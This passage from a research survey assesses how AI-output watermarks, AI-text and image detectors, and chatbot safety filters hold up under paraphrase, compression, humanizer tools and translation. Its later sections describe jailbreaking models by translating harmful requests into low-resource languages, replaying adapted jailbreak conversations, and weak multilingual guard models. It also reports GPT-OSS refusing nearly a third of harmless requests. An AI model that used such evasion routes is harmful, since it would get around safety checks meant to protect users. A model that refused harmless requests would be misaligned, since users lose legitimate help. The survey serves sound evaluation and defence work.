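Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores for marked (m) and unmarked (u) pictures. After one edit, the six schemes for which this measure was informative kept only 56 to 70% of their original d′, although most were still detectable nearly every time. After five successive edits, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%. Detection stayed at 100% for five schemes, but d′ fell for four of them. In tests on HSTR and Tree-Ring, a stronger mark left a larger gap between marked and unmarked pictures after editing, but reduced picture quality somewhat.

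### Adding a second watermark

Bulychev and colleagues observed that adding and removing a watermark are similar tasks, since both slightly change a picture to alter a detector's verdict. They therefore tested six watermarking methods as attacks on eight watermarks, using two sets of images. For marks added to finished pictures, the most effective attack was usually to apply the same method again with a different message. This removed StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal marks with less than half the visible damage of the strongest *WAVES* attacks. For the two marks built in during generation, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, only ZoDiac brought detection close to zero. ZoDiac has an image model redraw the picture, so the redrawing may have contributed as much to that result as the second mark did.

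The team describes the attacker as an average internet user with no technical knowledge, which somewhat understates the effort. The attacker has to know which watermark the picture carries or train a classifier to identify it, as the team did with 88 to 95% accuracy. Repeating the team's method also requires the watermark's embedding software, which a company can keep private. The attack therefore falls between using an off-the-shelf model and tailoring an attack to the defense.

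Removing a watermark may not be enough to make an image pass as ordinary. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained detectors that caught at least 99% of the output of six removal methods at a target false-positive rate of 1%. In a stricter test of five of the methods, only 1 of 750 images lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and evaded the removal detector.

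Such a detector could be useful to a platform that can train it on samples from each removal method. The experiments don't show whether it would work on methods missing from its training data. Retraining can help, though. Pictures altered to fool one detector did so 99.97% of the time, but a newly trained detector separated them from clean pictures perfectly.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks on AI output to be robust, reliable, effective and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems). Providers have to meet these criteria only as far as current technology allows, given the kind of content and the cost. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the duty now covers older generative systems as well as new ones, and that providers that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,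 whichever is higher.

Following the voluntary Code of Practice does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. About 190 organizations had signed the Code by August, according to Anthropic. The European Commission said it would assess the Code's adequacy together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, and will review the text at least every two years.

For images, the European Commission's Code generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four legal criteria. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that no technical solution at all currently meets them. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only layer. The Code requires a watermark in text longer than 200 tokens, but accepts that it may be less reliable in such text than in very long text.

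In tests, image watermarks come closer than text watermarks to meeting the Code's requirements. Several built-in image marks survive compression, blur and ordinary AI edits. Their main weakness is regeneration, which the Code classifies as malicious. Text watermarks are most vulnerable to paraphrase and translation, which are among the edits the Code classifies as typical. One paraphrase cut detection of 300-token passages to between 55 and 81%. The requirement starts at 200 tokens, far below the 800 at which Kirchenbauer's team found detection reliable.

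That gap doesn't necessarily put a provider in breach, because the law requires only what is technically feasible, and nobody has yet settled how to measure that. Until recognized benchmarks exist, the Code allows signatories to rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. Signatories may also restrict text detectors to verified expert users, so outside evidence on the marks now in use will depend largely on who gets access.

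## Tests of detectors for AI-generated text and images

Detectors rely on traces that AI models leave unintentionally, unlike watermarks, which are added on purpose. Editing can remove these traces from AI-generated work, but it can also add similar ones to human work. Most tests have measured only the removal of traces, so they give an incomplete and sometimes wrong account of how detectors fail.

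### How text detectors work

Likelihood-based detectors need no training examples. They run a text through a language model and measure how probable each word is under that model, since AI text tends to use more probable words than human text does. The simplest detectors average these values. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the probability of the passage falls, because most changes make AI text less probable. Fast-DetectGPT does the same more quickly, and Binoculars compares the values from two related models. Trained detectors are classifiers that learn from labeled examples of human and AI writing. One of them, RADAR, was trained against a paraphraser to make it harder to fool.

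### DIPPER and the first benchmarks

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, the paraphraser that Sadasivan's team also ran on watermarked text. DIPPER rewords whole paragraphs, and the user sets how many words it changes and how much it reorders. Its training data came from different English translations of the same foreign novels, which serve as paraphrases of each other. Krishna's team used DIPPER to reword 300-token AI passages once each, then counted how many each detector still flagged at a 1% false-positive rate.

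Paraphrasing at the strongest setting reduced DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2 XL text from 70.3% to 4.6%. It reduced the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier on GPT-3.5 text from 30.0% to 15.6%. OpenAI withdrew that classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. On an automatic measure of meaning, most of the paraphrases were at least as close to the original as a typical human paraphrase.

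The DetectGPT figure is the best known and the least typical. It comes from text by GPT-2 XL, which was already an old, small model. At the same threshold, DetectGPT detected none of the GPT-3.5 text, even before paraphrasing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught less than 15% of the unedited text from each of the three models in the main test. On a second task, long answers to questions, paraphrasing lowered the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier only slightly, from 40.5% to 38.1%. In 2023, these detectors missed most text from the stronger models even when it was unedited.

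Krishna's team proposed a defense called retrieval, in which an AI company would store everything its models write and let people search that text for close matches. A paraphrase usually keeps the subject matter and many of the words, so a search can still find the original. With 15 million stored passages, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia, at a 1% false-positive rate. The theoretical limit on detection doesn't apply, because retrieval doesn't depend on AI writing differing from human writing.

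Retrieval's detection rate for the Wikipedia collection was lower with 15 million stored passages than with one million (90.0%), and a popular service that answers millions of requests a day could produce 15 million passages in a few days. The search caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases that were only 20 words long. It also can't detect text from models that people run on their own computers, and a company would have to store the replies it gives users and guard against the search tool revealing them.

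The next large test was *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 6 million AI texts from 11 models. It covers eight kinds of writing and 11 kinds of edit, from paraphrases to extra spaces. The team found that the edits, unfamiliar models and changes in how a model chose its words easily fooled the 12 detectors it tested.

Less than a year later, the two best teams in a contest on the same benchmark scored 99.3% on unedited text and 97.7% on edited text, according to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025). This is an improvement, but the contest tested whether one detector could withstand 11 edits that competitors knew in advance, so the scores don't show how the detectors would handle new ones. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a newer detector, reports that cleaning the input largely neutralizes RAID's character-level edits, but that changes to the wording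 remain difficult to handle.

### Editing human text as well

In these paraphrase tests, the comparison texts by people stayed unedited. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran a two-sided test instead. They took 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from RAID, and the same numbers from another benchmark, DetectRL, and applied each edit to both classes. They then calculated two versions of the AUROC for each of nine detectors:

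one-sided = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

Here S is the detector's score, H and M are the human and machine texts, and the subscript a marks edited versions. They also set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unedited human texts, choosing it on half of those texts and checking it on the other half. This gave them the share of edited human texts that each detector would wrongly flag in use.

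The difference is largest for zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page but which software reads as part of the text. These are the RAID results for six of the detectors:

| Detector | AUROC, no edit | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Edited AI texts flagged | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
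| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

The log-likelihood detector, which averages word probabilities, flags nearly all text that contains the invisible characters, whether a human or an AI wrote it. It therefore appears almost perfect in a one-sided test, where only the AI texts are edited. On DetectRL, it and the log-rank detector flagged every edited human text. In the RADAR row, the one-sided AUROC is high because edited AI texts outscored most unedited human texts, but RADAR caught none of those AI texts because none exceeded the threshold.

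Fast-DetectGPT's results depend on which language models it uses to calculate probabilities. With the pair its developers recommend, it separated unedited human and AI texts slightly better than with the model in the table, but it flagged 99.9% of the edited human texts instead of 2%.

These false-positive rates are a worst case. The edit inserted so many invisible characters that practically no run of three letters stayed intact, whereas a writer who copies a sentence from a web page might pick up one or two. Shill and Nandi don't report how many it takes to cause a false positive. Their broader result also rests on other edits. Across both benchmarks, they tested 162 detector-edit pairs. The edit raised the one-sided AUROC in 39 of them, and the increase was statistically significant in 31. None showed a significant gain in the two-sided test.

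### What paraphrasing and synonyms do now

Shill and Nandi also repeated the DIPPER test on all nine detectors. The AUROCs below are one-sided, and the detection rates use the threshold that flags 1% of unedited human texts.

| Detector | AUROC, no edit | AUROC, DIPPER | Detection, no edit | Detection, DIPPER | Detection, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.94 | 74% | 68% | 30% |
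| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 58% | 53% | 23% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 38% | 26% | 11% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 23% | 7% | 9% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 23% | 19% | 17% |

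Paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a strict threshold. This can happen because paraphrasing makes the scores of AI texts more alike. The lowest scores rise above those of many human texts, which improves the AUROC, while some of the highest fall below the threshold. DIPPER also leaves traces that detectors can pick up.

Shill and Nandi conclude that a single pass through DIPPER no longer evades most detectors. Their conclusion holds for Binoculars and most versions of Fast-DetectGPT, but Lastde and the two simplest detectors lost more than half of their detections. The test also doesn't repeat the 2023 experiment, because DetectGPT wasn't among the nine detectors tested.

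At this threshold, Binoculars also flagged 14% of human texts that DIPPER had reworded, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Whether these are false accusations is debatable, because an AI model chose many of the words. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, examined this kind of mixed text directly. They started from 1,800 human texts and used four open models to rewrite them, to write new texts from scratch, and to rewrite those new texts.

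| Text | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | 91% | 94% |
| AI text, rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Human text, rewritten by a model | 31% | 15% |

Having the same model rewrite its own text therefore does little to help it evade detection. But if students had a chatbot rewrite their own drafts, the detector would flag only 15 to 31% of those students. A teacher who forbids this would miss most violations, and a teacher who allows it would wrongly accuse the students who were flagged, so a detection rate is hard to interpret until someone has decided what the detector should catch.

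Synonym swaps lowered the detection rates of seven of the nine detectors more than DIPPER's paraphrasing did. The swaps replaced about a fifth of the words and, by an automatic measure, preserved meaning somewhat better than paraphrasing. They cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. AI text consists largely of probable words, so replacing them with less probable ones removes much of what a likelihood-based detector measures. The two trained detectors' rates fell less, but they had caught only about a quarter of the AI texts before the swaps. Even after the swaps, Binoculars caught more AI texts than RADAR did on unedited text.

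Binoculars' AUROC was 0.85 on unedited texts, 0.67 when Shill and Nandi swapped synonyms only in the AI texts, and 0.80 when they swapped synonyms in the human texts too. Editing both classes therefore preserved most of the difference between them, although both moved toward the human end of the scale. Which test is more relevant depends on who makes the edit. Word processors and grammar checkers change everybody's writing, so their effects should be tested by editing both classes. When someone swaps synonyms to hide AI text, the detector has to distinguish that text from human writing that hasn't been edited this way, so the drop from 74% to 30% is the relevant result.

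### Cleaning the input

Software can undo some edits before the text reaches the detector. Shill and Nandi removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones and reduced repeated spaces to one. Removing the zero-width characters restored 97% of the affected texts exactly, and the log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate on them dropped from 98.5% to 1.0%. Cleaning returned detection of texts with look-alike letters to 86–103% of its original level, depending on the detector, and detection of texts with extra spaces to 90–100%.

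The results for look-alike letters depend partly on preparation, because the 47-entry replacement table covers the substitutions that RAID uses. A much larger standard table removed more of the substituted characters but gave worse results overall. It altered 15% of the unedited texts, compared with 3% for the small table, and raised the false-positive rate of four detectors. An operator who doesn't know which letters an evader will choose therefore can't block them all without some drawback.

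Cleaning can't undo a synonym swap, because nothing in the text shows which word was there before. Shill and Nandi also tried a defense that paraphrases every text before scoring it, so that an evader can't control the exact words the detector sees. In a sample of 200 texts, this lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unedited text from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser's own style hid much of the difference between human and AI writing.

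For eight of the nine detectors, detection depended more on which model had written the text than on any of the edits. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but did worse than chance on text from MPT, an older model, when MPT chose its words at random in proportion to their probability. Text length also affected detection. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74% on texts of 50 words, but at the same threshold it flagged 61% of human texts that short. Both benchmarks contain only English text from 2024, so the rates could be quite different for current models.

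### Paraphrasers built to evade

Commercial detectors are harder to fool than most of the detectors in academic tests. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on AI passages and reported the average probability of human authorship that each detector assigned. Asking a model to paraphrase the text had little effect on either detector, while DIPPER had some effect. Look-alike letters raised Pangram's human probability slightly and barely affected GPTZero. StealthRL, a paraphraser trained against open detectors, also failed, although Shill and Nandi cite a test in which it reduced detection to 0.1%.

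The team then found that both products can mistake a base model's output for human writing. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers turn it into a chatbot by training it to follow instructions. Given the first sentence of a human text, the base version of Llama-3-8B wrote continuations that GPTZero rated 96.7% likely to be human and Pangram rated 98.8%. For the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. So the detectors seem to respond largely to the effects of instruction training.

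Xu and colleagues lightly trained base models to turn AI paraphrases back into the human passages behind them, using 11,757 pairs. They then passed 256 AI passages through the new paraphraser up to ten times. Both detectors gave the text a higher probability of being human-written after each round, and the method balanced evading detection and preserving meaning better than any alternative they tried. They never optimized it against the detectors. When they trained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's service, however, its paraphrases stayed coherent but the detectors still recognized them as AI-generated.

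The meaning also drifted with each round, perhaps more than the scores show. After ten rounds, both detectors rated a news item about a police training exercise 100% likely to be human-written, and the AI model that scored the meaning gave it 9 out of 10. But the rewrite had moved an event from 2016 to November 2018.

Commercial "humanizers", which companies sell to help AI-generated text evade detectors, often alter its content. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) examined the output of 11 such tools and the scores it received from seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave the output of nine tools a probability of 0.60 or more of being human-written, and the best tool reached 0.96. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quotations were only sample phrases,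 but the highest-scoring tool also lost 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names.

These results are hard to place on the scale of effort because building a paraphraser that evades detectors takes skill, but using one takes no more than a subscription and is as easy as asking a chatbot to reword an essay. However, many of the successful rewrites change dates and names, which would matter to a newspaper even if a student might not notice or care. Those rewrites don't count as simple transformations because they no longer keep the meaning.

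Humanized text can retain some trace of AI authorship. Jev, a general-purpose AI model prompted only to identify who had produced each text, distinguished human originals from humanized versions with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.65 for Binoculars. However, at its default threshold, Jev misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

### Image detectors under compression and blur

Image detectors rely on traces of the generation process, such as regular relations between neighboring pixels that arise when a model enlarges its internal version of a picture. Compression and blur can disturb these traces because they alter fine detail, but in tests the effect varies greatly from one detector to another.

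For *DailyBench* (2026), Jiang, Tang and colleagues trained 14 detectors, including their own, on pictures from a recent image model. They then tested the detectors on pictures from seven current models, with and without edits. The table shows the accuracy of eight of the detectors. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | No edit | JPEG quality 75 | JPEG quality 50 | Strong blur |
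|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD (the team's own) | 96.0% | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| LTD | 92.8% | 93.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| DINO-Det | 92.6% | 90.8% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| B-Free | 91.8% | 92.4% | 85.1% | 70.2% |
| Effort | 91.2% | 91.1% | 85.7% | 92.7% |
| NPR | 89.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% | 87.5% |
| DDA | 84.0% | 77.9% | 57.1% | 81.1% |
| ForgeLens | 76.5% | 70.3% | 54.9% | 51.3% |

At quality 75, ten of the 14 detectors lost less than two percentage points, so an ordinary upload would barely affect most of them. Some lost far more at quality 50. DDA lost 27 points there but was hardly affected by blur, while B-Free was vulnerable to blur but not to compression. A test that used only one of these edits would therefore rank the detectors in the wrong order for the other.

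As with text, the source of the content mattered more than most edits. Without the new training, several detectors that had scored 91 to 96% on an older benchmark scored 52 to 79% on pictures from current models.

*TextRich* (2026), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, tested five detectors on a collection of about 12,000 posters, receipts, tables and similar images, half of them made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Only NPR worked well, finding 81% of the AI images, while none of the others found more than 17%. After JPEG compression at quality 65, NPR found almost none, though blur made practically no difference. JPEG compression also hurt NPR more than blur did in *DailyBench*, but the drop there was much smaller. *TextRich* used the published version of NPR, whereas Jiang's team had retrained it.

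Compression does not always weaken a detector much. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on inpainting, in which an AI model replaces part of a real photograph. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on uncompressed pictures and 0.66 at JPEG quality 60. The researchers attribute the small drop to the detector's training, which included pictures compressed several times. This result is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because an AUROC of 0.68 is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

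Their results for fully regenerated pictures are more convincing. On images from Stable Diffusion 2, the same detector went from 0.96 to 0.93 after compression at quality 60. DIMD, a detector from 2022, went from 1.00 to 0.99, but PatchCraft fell from 0.98 to 0.60. A detector can therefore withstand fairly heavy compression, but its score on clean pictures isn't enough to tell whether it will.

### When real and fake files have different histories

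Accuracy can also drop under compression because of the file formats in the test collection. Many collections pair photographs saved as JPEGs with AI pictures saved as PNGs, a format that keeps every pixel exactly. A detector that recognizes only the marks of JPEG compression, and calls every picture without them AI-made, would be right every time on such a collection. If a researcher then saved all the pictures as JPEGs, the detector would call them all real and its accuracy would fall to 50%. The detector could never recognize AI pictures, so the drop wouldn't show that compression had broken a working one.

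Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a detector that passes each picture through an image model's encoder and decoder and measures how much the picture changes, since AI pictures usually change less. On 800 photographs and 700 AI pictures, its AUROC rose from 0.740 without compression to 0.762 at JPEG quality 50. Compression appeared to help because the photographs were already JPEGs and the AI pictures were PNGs, so the first round of compression affected the two classes differently.

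Zhou and Wang then saved every picture as a high-quality JPEG before starting. This halved the rise, from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from one image generator, BigGAN, whose small, enlarged pictures became much easier to detect after compression. File format therefore explains only part of the anomaly. The correction is also incomplete, because the photographs had already been compressed before this step.

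Other details of the test had larger effects. Replacing the component that measures how much a picture has changed raised the AUROC on clean pictures from 0.740 to 0.825. Cropping the pictures instead of resizing them reversed the trend, and compression then lowered the AUROC to 0.693. Either choice could affect whether a paper reports the method as robust.

Even when both classes are saved as JPEGs, different compression settings can reveal which class an image belongs to. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested a combination of detectors on JPEGs of 1,000 photographed faces and 1,000 AI-generated faces. A JPEG file stores its quantization steps in a header. In the 250 files per class that the team checked, all the photographs had one set of steps and all the AI-generated faces had another, so a program could tell them apart from the headers alone.

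The best single detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces. On 80 screenshots, six models, including that one and the combination, gave results statistically indistinguishable from chance. Screenshots put real and AI pictures through similar processing, so the detectors may have lost a clue that compression had given them, or they may have failed because screenshots look nothing like faces. Singh and colleagues can't tell which, and say that finding out would require re-encoding the real and AI faces identically and scoring them again.

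The same doubt applies to part of the *TextRich* result. All its AI images are PNGs, while some of the real ones, including the screenshots and commercial posters, are JPEGs. This difference may have raised NPR's original score in some categories and so exaggerated the later drop. NPR can't simply be flagging every PNG, though, because it missed nearly all the AI-made tables.

Tests that use one-sided text edits or mismatched image files are flawed because one class has gone through a process that the other has not. In text tests, the researcher creates this difference by editing only the AI samples, while image files usually differ before the researcher receives them. Either difference can hide a failure, as when invisible characters made a useless detector look perfect. It can also make a detector appear to lose an ability it never had.

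Layout can also reveal whether text is AI-generated. Wang, Zhu and Chen cite earlier work which found that line breaks alone separate human from AI writing in several scientific collections, so they repeated their own comparison without line breaks. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT still did worse than chance on human texts that 2026 models had rewritten, so layout didn't cause that result.

Wrong labels can make a detector appear to fail when it has worked correctly. Shill and Nandi checked the ready-made test sets in DetectRL and found that in one of them, 336 of the 1,008 texts labeled human were actually AI-written. A perfect detector would appear to have a 33% false-positive rate on that set. About a third of the human examples in the matching training set were also mislabeled, so a detector trained on it would learn to treat AI writing as human. Shill and Nandi avoided both problems by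 sampling from the original collection, where the labels were correct.

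## Safety filters and refusal training under translation and rewording

Chatbots can read many languages, but their developers do most safety training in English. A model may therefore understand a translated request without having learned to refuse it. In 2023, GPT-4 engaged with 79% of a set of harmful requests when each was tried in four languages and counted if any one worked. By 2026, translation alone had little effect on several models, though some still answered more than a tenth of translated requests.

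### Abilities that safety training did not cover

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this problem mismatched generalization. A language model first learns languages, codes and file formats from a huge, varied collection of text. Safety training comes later and uses a narrower set of examples. If a request takes a form that was common in the first collection but absent from the second, the model can follow it but has not been trained to refuse requests like it.

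On this account, the risk is greatest in languages that a model handles fairly well but that its safety training left out. If it can barely handle a language, it can't give a useful answer. Wei and colleagues expect larger models to make the problem worse unless safety training expands too, because larger models can handle more languages and formats. They also argue that a safety filter should be as capable as the model it guards, since otherwise the model will be able to interpret requests that the filter can't.

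Wei's team used the idea to design new attacks, which worked on GPT-4 and Claude. This is good evidence that the idea is useful, but it doesn't prove why the attacks worked, because the team could only infer what the companies' safety training had left out.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) ran the best-known test of translation, reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They took 520 harmful instructions from a public benchmark, translated them into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English, and people sorted them by whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it, or produced something unclear, such as nonsense or a translation of the question.

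The table shows English, Hindi and the four low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The last column leaves out the unclear answers.

| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear | Engaged, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
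| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

The 79% figure counts a request as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in any of the four low-resource languages, so comparing it with the 1% for English mixes the effect of translation with the effect of having four tries. Zulu alone is a fairer comparison, and its 53% is still a very large increase. Four tries also can't explain the whole 79%, because the same count for Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi was only 11%.

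### Harmful answers and useful ones

An answer that engages with a harmful request may still be of little use. Yong's team did not score whether the advice was correct, but noticed that it was less detailed than the advice a popular English jailbreak obtained. Some answers were unclear because GPT-4 misread the request. For example, it took a request for a computer script to be about a play.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two problems separately:

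harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant answers / all answers

GPT-4's harmful rate was 25 to 38% in nine low-resource languages and at most 2% in nine high-resource ones. Its following rate was 65 to 82% in the low-resource languages and at least 98% in the high-resource ones. The researchers called the higher harmful rate in low-resource languages the "harmfulness curse" and the lower following rate the "relevance curse".

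Because the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, it overstates how often an attempt works. In Igbo, the harmful rate was 38% and the following rate 72%, so about 27% of all answers were harmful. The last column of the table above gives the harmful rate for Yong's results. By this measure, Hmong is the most vulnerable language, at 86%, although GPT-4 engaged with only 29% of the requests in Hmong. The 29% reflects the risk at the time, but the 86% suggests that the risk could rise with later models, since a model that becomes fluent in Hmong will produce fewer irrelevant answers but won't necessarily refuse more often.

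Shen and colleagues also tried to fix this by training a small Llama 2 model on translated safety examples. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. They attributed the smaller drop to the small amount of low-resource text in the model's original training.

### What had changed by 2026

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) repeated the translation test on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, using Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu). Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). Poor translation is unlikely to explain the low rates, because the researchers kept only the 47 requests that the software had translated best. But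 with so few requests, each one changes a rate by about two percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between languages.

Longer conversations worked much better. The researchers replayed 55 conversations that people had used to jailbreak a model in English. Native speakers corrected each opening message and then continued the conversation, adapting to the model's replies.

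| Language | Replayed conversation | Native speaker | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

These attacks succeeded less often when machine-translated than in English, and the models gave more irrelevant answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu. According to the paper's conclusion, human translators raised the success rates in those two languages by 28.6% and 30.6%. Those figures do not match the table, where the gains are 12.3 and 12.7 percentage points, or about 27% and 26% in relative terms.

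Marx and Dunaiski credit the gains to better translation. However, the success rate also rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so adapting to the replies could account for all of the gain. Success rates in isiZulu also varied by speaker, from 29% to 79%. A conversation in which a person keeps adjusting to the model is not a simple transformation, so the relevant result for translation itself is the low success rate for single requests.

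A larger test found that translation still matters for some models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 200 harmful requests into 60 languages and sent them to eight models that anyone can download. They also made harmless requests with the same sentence structure. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, original English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
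|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus (70B) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

In English, Olmo ranks among the safest of these models and Llama ranks last, but after translation Olmo ranks last. GPT-OSS resists translation partly because it refuses many requests, including nearly a third of the harmless ones. That share may be an overestimate, because safety experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. Qwen3.5 did almost as well on the harmful requests while refusing few harmless ones, so a model can resist translation without refusing so much.

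Rewording had a smaller effect. Neuwinger and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each request, and on the direct requests in the table, the paraphrases worked no better than the originals. On a second set of requests, which already used misleading framing, paraphrases succeeded more often against all seven models compared, but by at most 3.7 percentage points. Unlike a text watermark, the harm in a request is still recognizable after rewording.

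### The refusal signal inside a model

Earlier research had found that refusing corresponds to one direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili push a model in that direction. For English, they subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, which gave a vector r_en. They did the same for each other language to get r_lang, then calculated

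retained signal = 100% × (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language push the model as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't push it along that direction, and a negative value means they push it the opposite way.

The team reports this measure for three models, which gives twelve pairs of language and model. With literal translations, the measure was between −7.4% and 8.6% for eleven pairs and 27.3% for Swahili in Llama. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture changed the measure little in most pairs.

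These results fit mismatched generalization. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili, so it evidently understood the request but did not refuse it. But a low score can have other causes. The models wrote poorly in several of these languages, and the splitting of Amharic script into many fragments may have distorted the measurements. A model could also refuse in another language through a different direction, which this measure would miss. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They tested only small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without specific safety training in African languages, so the low scores don't conflict with the low attack rates on larger commercial chatbots.

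### Guard models that claim many languages

A guard model is a safety filter built from a language model. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, according to their developers, but much of the multilingual training data for such tools is machine-translated from English.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested both in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or insults. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. A guard that understands the language should score the hateful sentences higher than the harmless ones.

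| Language | Qwen3Guard (8B): AUROC | Hateful missed | Harmless flagged | PolyGuard: AUROC | Hateful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.87 | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 9.3% | 30.5% | 0.82 | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 63.4% | 28.7% | 0.59 | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 77.1% | 19.9% | 0.54 | 40.0% | 56.7% |

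In Arabic and Hindi, both guards performed close to chance. Native speakers did far better on the same sentences, scoring 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average AUROC in the other nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but raised it only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and left it at 0.54 in Hindi.

The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi is online. Lists of supported languages usually don't specify the script, and these guards might do better with Hindi written in Devanagari. The guards also flagged the smallest share of harmless sentences in Hindi, so a company that published only its false alarm rates could make the guards look best in the language where they protect users least.

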